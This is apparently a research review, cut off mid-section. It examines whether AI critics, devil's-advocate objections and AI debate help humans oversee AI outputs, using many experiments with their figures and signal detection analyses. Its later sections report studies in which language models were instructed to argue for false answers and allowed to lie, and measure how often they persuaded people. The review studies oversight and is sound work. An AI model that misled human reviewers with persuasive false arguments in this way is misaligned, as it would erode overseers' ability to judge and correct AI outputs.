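The details suggest that the missing recommendation explains the result better than the arguments do. When the AI was wrong, the evaluative version's arguments mostly favoured the wrong provision, so they are unlikely to have led many people to the right one. The points against the wrong provision may have helped some people, but 74 percent were correct despite the misleading balance of argument. Without a highlighted answer, people may have relied more on their own reading of the post.

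A rough signal detection analysis gives a similar result. It counts choosing the right provision when the AI is wrong as catching an error, and choosing a wrong provision when the AI is right as a false alarm. People with the highlighted suggestion had a d' of about 1.0 and a c of 0.6, meaning that they leaned towards accepting the AI's answer. People with evaluative AI had a d' of about 1.6 and a c of 0.1. On the face of it, evaluative AI made people better at spotting the AI's errors and less inclined to accept its answers.

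But someone who ignored the AI and chose the right provision 78 percent of the time would have almost the same scores, a d' of 1.5 and a c of 0. Evaluative AI may therefore have raised d' only by weakening the AI's influence, without helping people examine its answer.

The study included a group without AI, whose accuracy would help to settle this, but the accuracy tests compare the two AI versions only with each other. People using evaluative AI would score between 74 and 82 percent overall, depending on how often the AI erred. If people without AI scored below 74 percent, evaluative AI would help them at any error rate, and if they scored above 82 percent, they would always do better without it. Between those figures, the answer would again depend on the AI's error rate.

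Benk and Miller come closer to separating the two changes in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026). They gave 290 people in Britain word puzzles and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set of 16 words. One group had no AI. Three groups received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time. Of these, one received only the recommendation, one also received an explanation, and one also had tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group had these tools but no recommendation.

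Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and neither did d'. The criterion did. The baseline c was 1.16, which means that people were strongly inclined to say that a theme was absent. All three groups with a recommendation had a lower c:

| Type of AI help | Change in c compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 |
| Recommendation and exploration tools | −0.21 |
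| Exploration tools only | −0.09 (not significant) |

Adding exploration tools to a recommendation made almost no difference to c. Removing the recommendation but keeping the tools brought c most of the way back to its level without AI. This supports the idea that recommendations themselves change people's judgement, and that showing alternatives alongside them does not undo the change. The evidence is only suggestive, because the gap between −0.21 and −0.09 is small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate. In addition, the tools let people explore alternatives but did not argue against the AI, so an explicit objection might have had a larger effect.

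In this experiment, a hit meant noticing a theme that was present, not catching an AI error, so the results don't measure how well people oversee AI. A lower c means that people said "present" more readily, whether or not the AI had advised it. To measure oversight, the researchers would have to compare how often people rejected the AI's advice when it was right and when it was wrong.

Benk and Miller call the change in criterion a hidden bias because accuracy alone does not reveal it. The effect is real but not necessarily harmful. If half the puzzles contained the theme and both kinds of mistake were equally bad, the best criterion would be 0. People without AI were far too reluctant to see a theme by that standard, and the recommendations moved them in the right direction. But the same change could be serious for the forensic analyst in the paper's opening example, who might accuse an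 innocent person.

The exploration tools also took time. People who had them without a recommendation spent an average of 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for people given only a recommendation. They showed no detectable gain in accuracy, although their d' improved more than any other group's between the practice puzzles and the test.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

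If seeing AI recommendations makes people over-rely on them, delaying the recommendations might help. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, tested "cognitive forcing functions", interface steps such as having people make their own decision before they see the AI's. These steps reduced overreliance significantly more than showing people explanations of the advice.

AI counterarguments should have to work better than asking people to make their own prediction before they see the AI's, since that step needs no second model and cannot mislead anyone with a false objection. In the experiment by Chiang and colleagues, all participants made their own predictions before they saw RiskComp's, so any benefit from the interactive advocate was in addition to any benefit from that step.

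People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited much more than others, so the steps may do least for the reviewers most likely to skim. There was also a trade-off between how well people performed with a design and how much they trusted and liked it. As Suh, Alperin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Don't Just Translate, Agitate*, people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Chiang and colleagues saw something similar in their most accurate groups.

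Suh and colleagues nevertheless want language models to act as devil's advocates against explanations of AI decisions. They offer sample instructions, which they say still need testing. Under one, the model points out when two standard methods of explaining a decision disagree about which facts mattered. Under another, it shows how a small change in the facts would reverse the decision.

The most unusual instruction is that when the user disagrees with the AI, the model should ask whether the AI might have noticed something the user missed. Most AI objectors challenge only the AI's advice, but this one would challenge whichever conclusion the user was about to reach. For example, if the contracts reviewer were about to reject a correct answer because of clause 22, it might ask her to check whether the contract was still in its first year.

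### Objections alongside a recommendation

Two older experiments tested counterarguments more directly. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), people had to identify deceptive reviews with the help of a model's prediction and explanation. Some also saw an explanation supporting the opposite conclusion, which reduced their overreliance on the model. They could still see the original prediction, so the improvement cannot have come from removing it.

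The result is more surprising because people had no way to check directly whether a review was deceptive. A dissenting explanation could only give them another way to read the same words or make them less confident in the first reading, since there was nothing like clause 22 to point them to. However, the researchers had chosen reviews that were difficult for the model, and as with RiskComp, extra doubt does less harm when the advice is often wrong. They also warn against generalising from a single task.

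The dissent was also less artificial than an objection made on instruction. The paper describes ways to obtain a second model whose predictions differ from the first model's, and shows that models that disagree in this way also give different explanations. The second model actually reaches a different conclusion, as a genuine dissenter would. But if someone selects it because it disagrees, its disagreement is weaker evidence about whether the first model is wrong than disagreement between two models chosen in advance.

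*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports an experiment in which 80 online workers judged whether factual claims were true. Some read a language model's verdict and explanation, and others read passages from a search engine. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the people with explanations were faster. But they relied too heavily on the explanations when these were wrong. Two-sided explanations, which gave reasons both for and against a claim, reduced this overreliance.

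Even so, people with two-sided explanations were not significantly more accurate than people with the search engine, and showing explanations and search results together was no better than showing search results alone. The models of 2023 made more factual errors than current ones, so the comparison might come out differently today. It still shows why AI objections should be tested against the original source as well as against one-sided AI advice. The contracts reviewer, for example, could spend a few minutes reading the contract instead of two paragraphs of argument about clause 9.

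A more recent experiment also found that people value the source. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people an AI's verdict on a series of claims, along with the AI's level of certainty. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict with one click. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict. Others saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, which could include contradictions between the documents and so worked as a mild objection to the AI's answer.

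Participants most often named the documents as their most useful source of information, whichever explanation they saw and whether or not the AI was right. They used the documents less when they had an explanation, but went back to them when the explanation seemed weak or incomplete. People who trusted the AI more relied more on its explanations, while those who trusted it less relied more on the documents. These are participants' own accounts, so they do not establish that reading the documents made anyone more accurate.

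In the experiment's pilot, Warren and colleagues at first asked people whether each claim was true and set no time limit. The first three participants often concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI's verdict or explanation. To get participants to engage with the AI, the researchers changed the question to whether to use its prediction or do more research, and set a limit of five minutes per claim.

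A reviewer with enough time and the evidence in front of her may therefore have little need for an AI objector, but many reviewers have neither. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite, when an AI's answers linked to outside sources, people opened at least one link only 22 to 28 percent of the time.

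## Experiments with AI critics and AI debate for human judges

Researchers in scalable oversight study how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Since 2022 they have tested whether AI objections help people judge answers about a text they have not read or a subject they do not know. The researchers usually know which answers are right, so they can measure any change in people's accuracy. AI critics have helped people find more flaws, and debates between AI systems have made judges more accurate in some experiments. It is less clear that either would help a reviewer whose AI is nearly always right.

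### How the protocols work

In a critique protocol, one model answers a question. A critic then reads the question and the answer and writes down what is wrong with the answer. The reviewer reads the answer and the critique, then judges the answer. The critique is assigned dissent unless the critic may reply that the answer is fine.

A debate starts with a question and two possible answers. The researchers assign one answer to each of two models, which are often copies of the same model. Both write an opening argument, and then, for a fixed number of rounds, each reads what the other has written and responds. The judge reads the exchange and picks an answer. Because the sides were assigned, the judge learns nothing from their disagreement and has to compare their arguments. In the contracts office, one model would argue that clause 9 allows thirty days' notice and the other that clause 22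 requires more. The second model would act as a devil's advocate, but the first could reply to its objections.

In a consultancy, researchers assign a single model an answer, which is right half the time, and the model argues for it while the judge asks questions. If the answer contradicts what the judge already thinks, the model is an assigned dissenter that nobody rebuts.

### Critics that point out flaws

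*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), from OpenAI, was the first large test of AI critics. Paid reviewers listed the flaws in short summaries of stories and articles. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could copy, edit or ignore. To test whether the critiques helped with real errors, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. One summary said that soldiers had taken a girl's mother, when in the story they took her father.

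Reviewers with AI critiques found the planted flaw 45 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for those without, and took about as long. The people who had planted the flaws also judged the reviewers' other comments, and found about 71 percent valid with AI help and 73 percent valid without it. But reviewers with help wrote more comments. Valid comments rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39.

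The researchers in this experiment made the critic write a critique of every summary, even perfect ones. Reviewers who saw critiques found fault with 78 percent of the model's own summaries, compared with 54 percent for reviewers who did not, and gave them lower ratings. Some of the extra criticism was surely deserved, but the figures do not show how much. The model could also estimate the probability that a summary had a flaw. Saunders and colleagues point out that this estimate could be used to decide whether to ask for a critique at all, which would make the critic selective.

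An earlier version of the experiment, in which people chose the better of two answers, was closer to the decision a reviewer actually makes. The researchers compared these choices with the combined judgement of five people working without help. Critiques written by people made the choices significantly more accurate, but those written by the model produced only small improvements that could have been due to chance. The researchers dropped this design because detecting an effect with it required much more work. Finding more flaws does not necessarily lead to better decisions, since a reviewer may find three small flaws in the better answer and none in the worse one.

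Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tried a critic on computer code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and to describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review. Contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, partly on whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug, and the researchers used these ratings to train the critic, called CriticGPT.

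CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did, even though the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code. On errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time.

CriticGPT also invented bugs, which McAleese and colleagues warn could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. The researchers could adjust the length, but combining the critic with a person worked better. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some but seldom added their own. These teams wrote more complete critiques than people working alone, and they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone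 while inventing fewer.

This is good evidence that people can filter out an AI critic's false objections, at least when they are experienced and can run the code. But the researchers tested the critiques on code with a known bug. The results therefore cover caught bugs and false claims about faulty code, but not how often a reviewer with CriticGPT would reject working code.

Another approach is to have people critique an AI's critiques. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this by having people critique AI answers to exam questions and then critique AI critiques of such answers. On mathematics questions from China's university entrance exam, a small model was right 46 percent of the time. People were right 53 percent of the time when critiquing its answers and 56 percent when critiquing its critiques, so most of the improvement came from the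 first step. The second step may be more useful for saving time. On an English exam with a larger model, people took 22 minutes to answer the questions themselves and 15 minutes to critique the AI's critiques.

*Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned pilot in which 50 students will review scientific work, commit to their first opinion, and then either read AI feedback or continue alone for the same length of time. The researchers will count how many serious problems the students find and how many they wrongly report.

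### Arguments for both answers

The first debate experiments with people found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long text took a question about it and wrote one convincing argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole text were no more accurate with these arguments than without them. To test whether judges needed to see each side respond to the other, the researchers added a round of counterarguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022). The judges still did about as well as people who saw no arguments.

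Two later studies, by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), were more encouraging. Both also used questions about a text that only the debaters could see, and both found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) says that many of the judges' mistakes with human consultants in the 2023 study happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent who had read the text could have pointed to it. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters helped judges find the right answer, while stronger consultants made judges less accurate because judges agreed with them more often.

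These results may differ from the earlier ones partly because the studies used different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues compared debate with no arguments, while the later studies' main result compares it with a consultant who argues for a false answer half the time. Such a consultant can make judges do worse than they would alone, so debate may beat consultancy without helping judges do much better than they would alone. Nemeth's comparison of devil's advocates with genuine dissenters had the same limitation.

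These comparisons also have a practical problem, because real reviewers usually know which answer the AI gave and that it is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recreated that situation with 192 people recruited online. Each person answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave an answer, discussed it with GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old, and answered again. When asked directly, the model got exactly three of each person's four questions right, but people knew only that it was correct most of the time. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both answers before the discussion.

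People who read both arguments were right 73 percent of the time and the others 69 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither group beat the model, which was right 75 percent of the time, so a person who accepted all its answers would have done at least as well.

The arguments made people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance. The arguments also made people move less towards the model's answer, and the researchers found no sign that this effect was stronger when the answer was wrong. This looks more like a general increase in doubt than better judgement. However, the researchers did not find that the arguments lowered accuracy when the model was right.

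### What one assigned argument does

The best evidence on a single assigned argument comes from a study of debate, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025). Its 68 human judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, judged whether specific claims about the disease were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants and could cite scientific sources. The judges could ask questions over three rounds.

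There were 448 consultancy sessions. The consultant argued for the judge's first answer in about half of them and against it in the rest:

| Judge's first answer | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The same answer | 135 | 90% |
| Wrong | The same answer | 90 | 19% |
| Wrong | The opposite, right answer | 83 | 75% |
| Right | The opposite, wrong answer | 140 | 49% |

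The last two rows show the effect of an always-on objection that nobody answers. It changed judges' minds in 75 percent of the cases where they were wrong and 51 percent of the cases where they were right, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. At those rates, objections improve accuracy only if judges start out wrong more than 40 percent of the time. These judges started out wrong in 37 percent of the sessions where the consultant opposed them, and their accuracy fell from 62.8 to 58.7 percent.

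The result would be much worse with a reliable AI, because the objector would mostly be arguing against correct answers. Suppose a reviewer is inclined to accept 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and reacts to objections as these judges did. She would catch about 37 of the errors but reject about 480 correct answers. A real reviewer could check the contract and might be less easily persuaded to reject correct answers.

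A signal detection analysis of all 448 sessions shows the same pattern. It counts rejecting the consultant's position as a hit when the position is wrong and as a false alarm when it is right. Hearing one side barely improved the judges' ability to tell whether the consultant was right (d' rose from about 0.6 for their first answers to about 0.7 after the consultancy), but it made them much more inclined to agree (c rose from 0 to about 0.7).

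Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and fell from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. The ten-point difference between the final scores is statistically significant, but each person judged many claims, so the sessions are not independent. Assuming judges in the debates did not favor "true" or "false", their d' rose from about 0.7 to about 1.1.

Most of the difference between the protocols came from judges with mainstream views, who gave up a correct answer in 23 percent of consultancy sessions but only 9 percent of debates. Sceptical judges improved with both protocols, and the difference between their final scores (69.0 percent for debate and 64.3 percent for consultancy) may be due to chance. Debate therefore worked mainly by protecting judges who were already right from a one-sided argument, rather than by persuading sceptics.

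That protection is worth less when the one-sided adviser is usually right. In the consultancies, people chose the right answer 84 percent of the time when the consultant argued for it and 37 percent of the time when the consultant did not. If they responded the same way to a consultant that was wrong only 5 percent of the time, they would be right about 82 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent after a debate. Debate would do better only if the consultant were wrong more than about 30 percent of the time. This calculation assumes that a model's unintended mistakes are as persuasive as the false arguments it writes on instruction, which may not be true.

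Rahman and colleagues used the same sources in both protocols but had no group that read only the sources, without a debate or a consultant. Some of the benefit of debate may therefore have come from two models picking out relevant evidence, since a single consultant argues for one side and may leave out the evidence against it.

### A larger test with a recent model

The most recent human experiments use a much stronger debater. Carro and colleagues, whose October 2026 paper also contains the deliberation results mentioned earlier, wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten technologies that most people know little about. Each pair had one true statement and one plausible falsehood. In one pair, for example, the United States either banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or funded research into them and decided they were not viable.

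Participants first chose a statement and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. In the debate on supersonic flights, one side pointed out that Concorde had begun commercial service in 1976. The other replied that a country cannot ban something that does not exist. Other participants questioned a single Claude consultant over three rounds. Everyone then chose again. They were not allowed to look anything up.

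The researchers analysed 507 human judgements from five experiments, each with different people. In two of the experiments, people read a debate, answered, and then discussed the question with either other people or two AI models. The table gives their answers before that discussion, so its last three rows all measure the effect of reading a debate.

| Experiment | People | Right before | Right after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
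|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |

The paper's main result, shown in the second row, is a gain of 16.3 percentage points that remains significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.028). Consultancy produced no gain. In a fifth experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a question on a different aspect of the same technology. They were right 58.4 percent of the time, not significantly better than guessing, so it is uncertain whether the benefit carries over to related questions.

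### How much of the gain was movement towards 50 percent

The group in the second row started below the 50 percent expected from guessing. This may have been chance, since guessing would put a group of 92 that far from 50 percent about one time in eight. It may also be because the researchers wrote the false statements to fit a common misconception, such as the belief that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Only 20 percent of the people who held the misconception chose the true statement at first.

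Because accuracy started below 50 percent, anything that unsettled people would tend to raise it towards 50 percent. If the debates had confused everyone into guessing, accuracy would have risen by 8.7 points, just over half of the reported gain. The final score of 57.6 percent is also not clearly better than guessing, since a group of this size would score at least that far from 50 percent about one time in six if everyone guessed.

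But the switching rates suggest that the debates did more than confuse people. Of the people who were wrong, 35 percent changed their answers, compared with 11 percent of those who were right. If the debates had only made people unsure, both groups would have switched equally often, and the same total number of switches would have raised accuracy by only about 4 points. In the consultancies, 41 percent of the people who were wrong and 44 percent of those who were right changed their answers, roughly as expected from random switching.

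Combining the three groups that read a debate gives a better estimate, because together they started close to 50 percent. Of these 324 people, 48.5 percent were right before reading the debate and 58.6 percent were right afterwards. The final score is clearly above chance, and movement towards 50 percent can explain hardly any of the improvement, so the effect of reading a debate is probably closer to 10 points than 16. The improvement ranged from 4 to 16 points across the groups, although all three read the same kind of debate.

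The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. A significant gain in one group and no gain in another do not establish that the groups differ. Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one between the final scores, 57.6 and 48.8 percent, about a quarter of the time. With all three debate groups combined, the figure is about 11 percent. The main problem is that only 80 people took part in the consultancy experiment. The result points in the same direction as Rahman and colleagues' larger comparison, so debate probably is better than a consultant who is wrong half the time, but Carro and colleagues' data alone are not enough to show it.

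Besides hearing from two sides instead of one, people in the debate groups read six arguments, while those in the consultancy group read three and could ask questions. Nobody tested six arguments from one side, or a debate in which both models argued for the same answer.

### Voting and confidence

The highest accuracy in the paper, 65.3 percent, comes from a simulated vote weighted by confidence. The researchers took individual judgements from people who had read the same debate, sorted them into 72 groups of three, and calculated what each group would have decided. A simple majority was right 62.5 percent of the time, and giving more weight to confident people raised this to 65.3 percent, a difference of two groups.

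Voting improved accuracy by about as much as we would expect if people made independent mistakes. In that case, if three people each have a 58.6 percent chance of being right, their majority will be right 62.8 percent of the time. A company could get this benefit by having three people review each answer separately, but it would have to pay for three reviews. Letting the reviewers talk seems to add nothing, since accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent after discussion with other people, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

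After reading a debate, people who were more confident were more often right. About 61 percent of the judgements people made without having discussed the debate with others were right. Among those made with at least 85 percent confidence, 75 percent were right, but these were only 28 percent of the judgements. An organisation could accept confident judgements and send the rest for review. That would be risky after a consultancy, which raised average confidence from 57 to 73 without improving accuracy.

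In the main debate experiment, people who began with the false general belief improved from 20 to 44 percent correct, so they were still wrong more often than right after the debates. Some of the statements may be less clear-cut than they look, because the researchers wrote them from sources such as NASA and did not have experts in each field check them.

### AI judges

Results with AI judges are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent, which may have been chance, and that of Gemma, a small open model, fell from 72 to 48 percent. The small models often favoured whichever argument came first. Elasky and colleagues got better results with critics that could agree or disagree with an answer. Where these critics helped, AI judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong answers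 and rejected right ones about as often as before, so they were better at telling the two apart. One critique produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. If that is also true of people, a company could save reviewers' time by replacing debate with a single objection, shown only when the critic disagrees with the answer.

### When debate helps

Debate has worked best when the debaters could see information that the judge could not. In the reading experiments, according to Elasky and colleagues, debate's advantage shrank when the judge could see the text too. They take this as a sign that some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than checking it better. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that their human judges gained more than their AI judges because the AI judges probably knew most of the facts already.

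A reviewer in the contracts office is somewhere in between. She has the whole contract, but if she has read only clause 9, the rest might as well be hidden. A debater who quotes clause 22 would give her what she needs. A search tool that listed every clause about notice periods would too, and it would be cheaper, but these experiments did not compare debate with such a tool.

Debaters also need to know more than the judge, as Elasky and colleagues' critics did in the cases where they helped. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people who were less confident beforehand improved about 4 points more than confident people, but that difference may be due to chance. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a chatbot had done better than either unaided people or the chatbot alone. On factual questions, people seem to have relied on their own knowledge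 when they had it and accepted the chatbot's answer when they didn't. That strategy will work less well as models come to know nearly everything their reviewers know.

Judges should also do better if they can check what the debaters say. In some of the reading experiments, debaters could support their claims with quotations that the system had verified, so a judge did not have to trust either side about what the text said. But being able to look things up is not enough. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers research 48 questions online, for about twenty minutes each, after reading GPT-4's answers, which were right 75 percent of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to check, which GPT-4 had written. For a question about translating a sentence into Lojban, the list included looking up the exact meaning of the word for "cry".

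For each wrong answer, experts judged that at least one suggestion on the list was likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth. Yet people with the lists were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for people without them. Both groups became more confident in the AI's answers after doing their research, even when the answers were wrong. The suggestions were questions rather than objections, and many were not useful, so a critic that named one likely mistake might have helped more.

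*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* offers a way to think about such failures. Its guarantees depend on how often a check would pass a false claim even when done properly, and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying it out. Both rates are low when a reviewer looks up whether clause 22 exists, but not when they decide whether it overrides clause 9, because someone without legal training could read both clauses carefully and still get the answer wrong.

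## Experiments on how often AI arguments persuade people of false answers

A model that objects to every output will sometimes argue against correct ones, which does harm when it persuades people. Researchers can measure how often people are persuaded of false answers by assigning an AI adviser a side to argue, whether or not that side is true. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) report four such experiments.

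Participants first answered 30 tricky two-choice questions and rated their confidence. For example, they had to say whether the water level in a swimming pool rises or falls when someone moves a rock from a floating canoe into the water. On average, they got about half the questions right. They then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered again. In most of the experiments, the advisor was a language model that was told to argue for one of the two answers and allowed to lie. Participants knew only that the advisor might not always be correct, and they could not look anything up.

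The first four conversations gave the adviser a track record. It argued for the right answer every time with some participants, for the wrong answer every time with others, and for the right answer half the time with the rest. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's first answer, much as an always-on objector would.

### Trust with and without feedback

Some participants learned the right answer after each conversation and others did not. The table shows how often the adviser, GPT-4.5, persuaded participants in the fifth conversation. In the third experiment, that conversation was about a question participants had answered correctly, with 95 percent confidence on average, so the adviser always argued for a wrong answer.

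| Experiment and final question | Feedback | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Second: participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Third: participant sure and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Third: participant sure and right | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38 and 48 percent in the last row may be due to chance, since those two conditions had only 97 participants. These people had shown some ability to recognise false arguments in the first four conversations, where an adviser that disagreed with them changed their minds 81 percent of the time when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. But resisting it earlier did not make them warier of it later. Other participants saw only a one-line message naming an answer as correct.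 When the message contradicted them and they had no feedback, they followed it 25 percent of the time if it was true and 32 percent if it was false, so the conversations seem to have helped people tell true answers from false ones.

Feedback led participants to distrust a model that gave bad advice, but also to put too much trust in one that gave good advice. After seeing the model proved right four times, two-thirds of participants gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of.

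This is a problem for an objector that opposes every answer, because when the AI is reliable, most of the objections are wrong. Reviewers who found out how each case ended would probably learn to ignore the objector, even when it was right. Without that feedback, they might keep accepting false objections.

People may follow an adviser even when they know it is unreliable. In the first experiment, participants rated the consistently wrong model 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, but it still persuaded them 61 percent of the time. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes a similar gap, in which corrective feedback changes what people say they believe about an AI but not how much they rely on it.

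### Objections from GPT-5 and from people

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants. Everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up choosing the adviser's answer 83 percent of the time with GPT-5 and 65 percent with a person. Those figures include conversations in which the adviser had agreed with them from the start. The final conversations are more useful here, because the adviser always objected and was right about half the time:

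| Adviser | Won people over when right | Won people over when wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 65% | 33% | 2.0 |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 63% | 1.2 |

With a ratio of 1.2, a reviewer who finds GPT-5's objection convincing should barely change her estimate of the chance of error. If 5 percent of outputs are wrong, Bayes' rule raises her estimate to only about 6 percent, compared with about 9 percent after a convincing objection from a person.

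Suppose she reviewed 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and reacted as these participants did. If GPT-5 objected to every output, she would catch 39 errors and reject about 600 right answers. If a person objected to every output, she would catch about 33 errors and reject about 310 right answers. Because GPT-5 is more persuasive, she would catch six or seven more errors with its objections but also reject nearly 300 more right answers. At these rates, having GPT-5 object to every output would improve accuracy only if more than about 45 percent of the outputs were wrong. For human objections, the threshold is about 34 percent.

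The participants' own results follow the same pattern. About half of them were right before the final conversation. Based on the percentages in the table, about 58 percent were right after talking to GPT-5 and about 66 percent after talking to a person, although the difference between those two figures could easily be due to chance.

The ratios are rough, because each percentage comes from only 60 or 70 people. GPT-5's true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.5, and the human ratio anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The top of GPT-5's range equals the ratio from Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment. The researchers also found no significant difference between GPT-5 and people in how much being right helped them persuade others. But the ratio for models was also low, at 1.1, in a larger set of 677 conversations from all four experiments, where models persuaded people 81 percent of the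 time when they were right and 71 percent when they were wrong.

A reviewer with the contract in front of her might do better than these participants, who also earned nothing extra for correct answers.

### When the reviewer is unsure

AI objections were also less informative for people who were less confident in their first answer, the people who seemed to need them most. From the same 677 conversations, Jones and colleagues estimated that people who were 50 percent confident would switch about as often for a false argument (82 percent) as for a true one (83 percent). At 90 percent confidence, the estimates were 60 percent for a false argument and 77 percent for a true one, so people were about 1.3 times as likely to switch when the argument was true.

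The first experiment ended with a question that people were unsure about. Their average confidence in their answers to it rose from 21 to 76 percent after the conversation, while their accuracy went from 51 to 47 percent. If the contracts reviewer doesn't know how notice periods work, a fluent objection may make her feel well informed without making her better able to judge the answer.

Although the models were told never to change sides, they conceded in 8 percent of the conversations in which they had to argue for a false answer, and in only 1 of the 1,467 in which they argued for a true one. A concession was therefore nearly conclusive evidence that the objection was wrong, but concessions were rare. Almost half of them came from a single question, and GPT-5 did not concede once in 702 conversations. An objector allowed to concede might do so more often, which would make it more like a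 selective critic.

### Holding a view and being seen to hold it

In Nemeth's studies, dissenters had less influence when the group knew that someone had asked them to object, even though the words were the same. The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues tests assigned arguments when listeners don't know they were assigned. Its human advisers were given sides at random, so about half of them had to argue against their own answer.

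Advisers who argued for their own first answer persuaded people 50 percent of the time in the final conversation, compared with 48 percent for those who argued against it. An adviser's real opinion made no detectable difference when the listener did not know the position had been assigned. Together with Nemeth's results, this suggests that devil's advocates lose influence mainly because other people know their role, not because they argue less well. But with only about 120 conversations, the experiment could have missed a difference of 15 percentage points.

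Sincerity did seem to affect which arguments succeeded:

| Human adviser argued | Won people over when right | Won people over when wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| For their own first answer | 56% | 43% | 1.3 |
| Against their own first answer | 74% | 26% | 2.8 |

On these figures, an assigned objection was better evidence than a sincere one. People may struggle to argue well for something they know is false, whereas a sincere but mistaken adviser can be convincing. Advisers who had got a question wrong could still argue well for the right answer when assigned to do so.

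Part of the pattern may be due to easier questions. Advisers who had to argue against their own answer had started out agreeing with the listener, and if both were right, the question was probably easy, which would make the false answer harder to defend. Each percentage also comes from only about 30 people, and the difference between the two rows was of borderline statistical significance. Even if people really are less convincing when they argue for something they know is false, that offers little reassurance about AI objectors, because GPT-5 won people over with false arguments 63 percent of the time.

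### Telling people about the AI's role

A company could tell reviewers that the objector argues against every answer. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a similar disclosure with 1,500 British adults, who each discussed a policy with a chatbot that argued for it. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among those who saw a label saying the content was AI-generated. It rose by only 6.3 points among people who also read the chatbot's instructions.

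The AI label probably had no effect because nearly everyone already knew they were talking to a machine. The instructions gave them new information, including that the chatbot had been told to persuade them and to hide that aim. An open devil's advocate does not hide its aim, so learning its role might produce less distrust.

The experiment concerned policy opinions with no right answers, so it cannot show whether people became better at separating good arguments from bad ones. If disclosure halved the success of true and false objections alike, the reviewer would reject fewer right answers but also catch fewer errors, and the likelihood ratio would not change.

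### Paying for accuracy and requiring the truth

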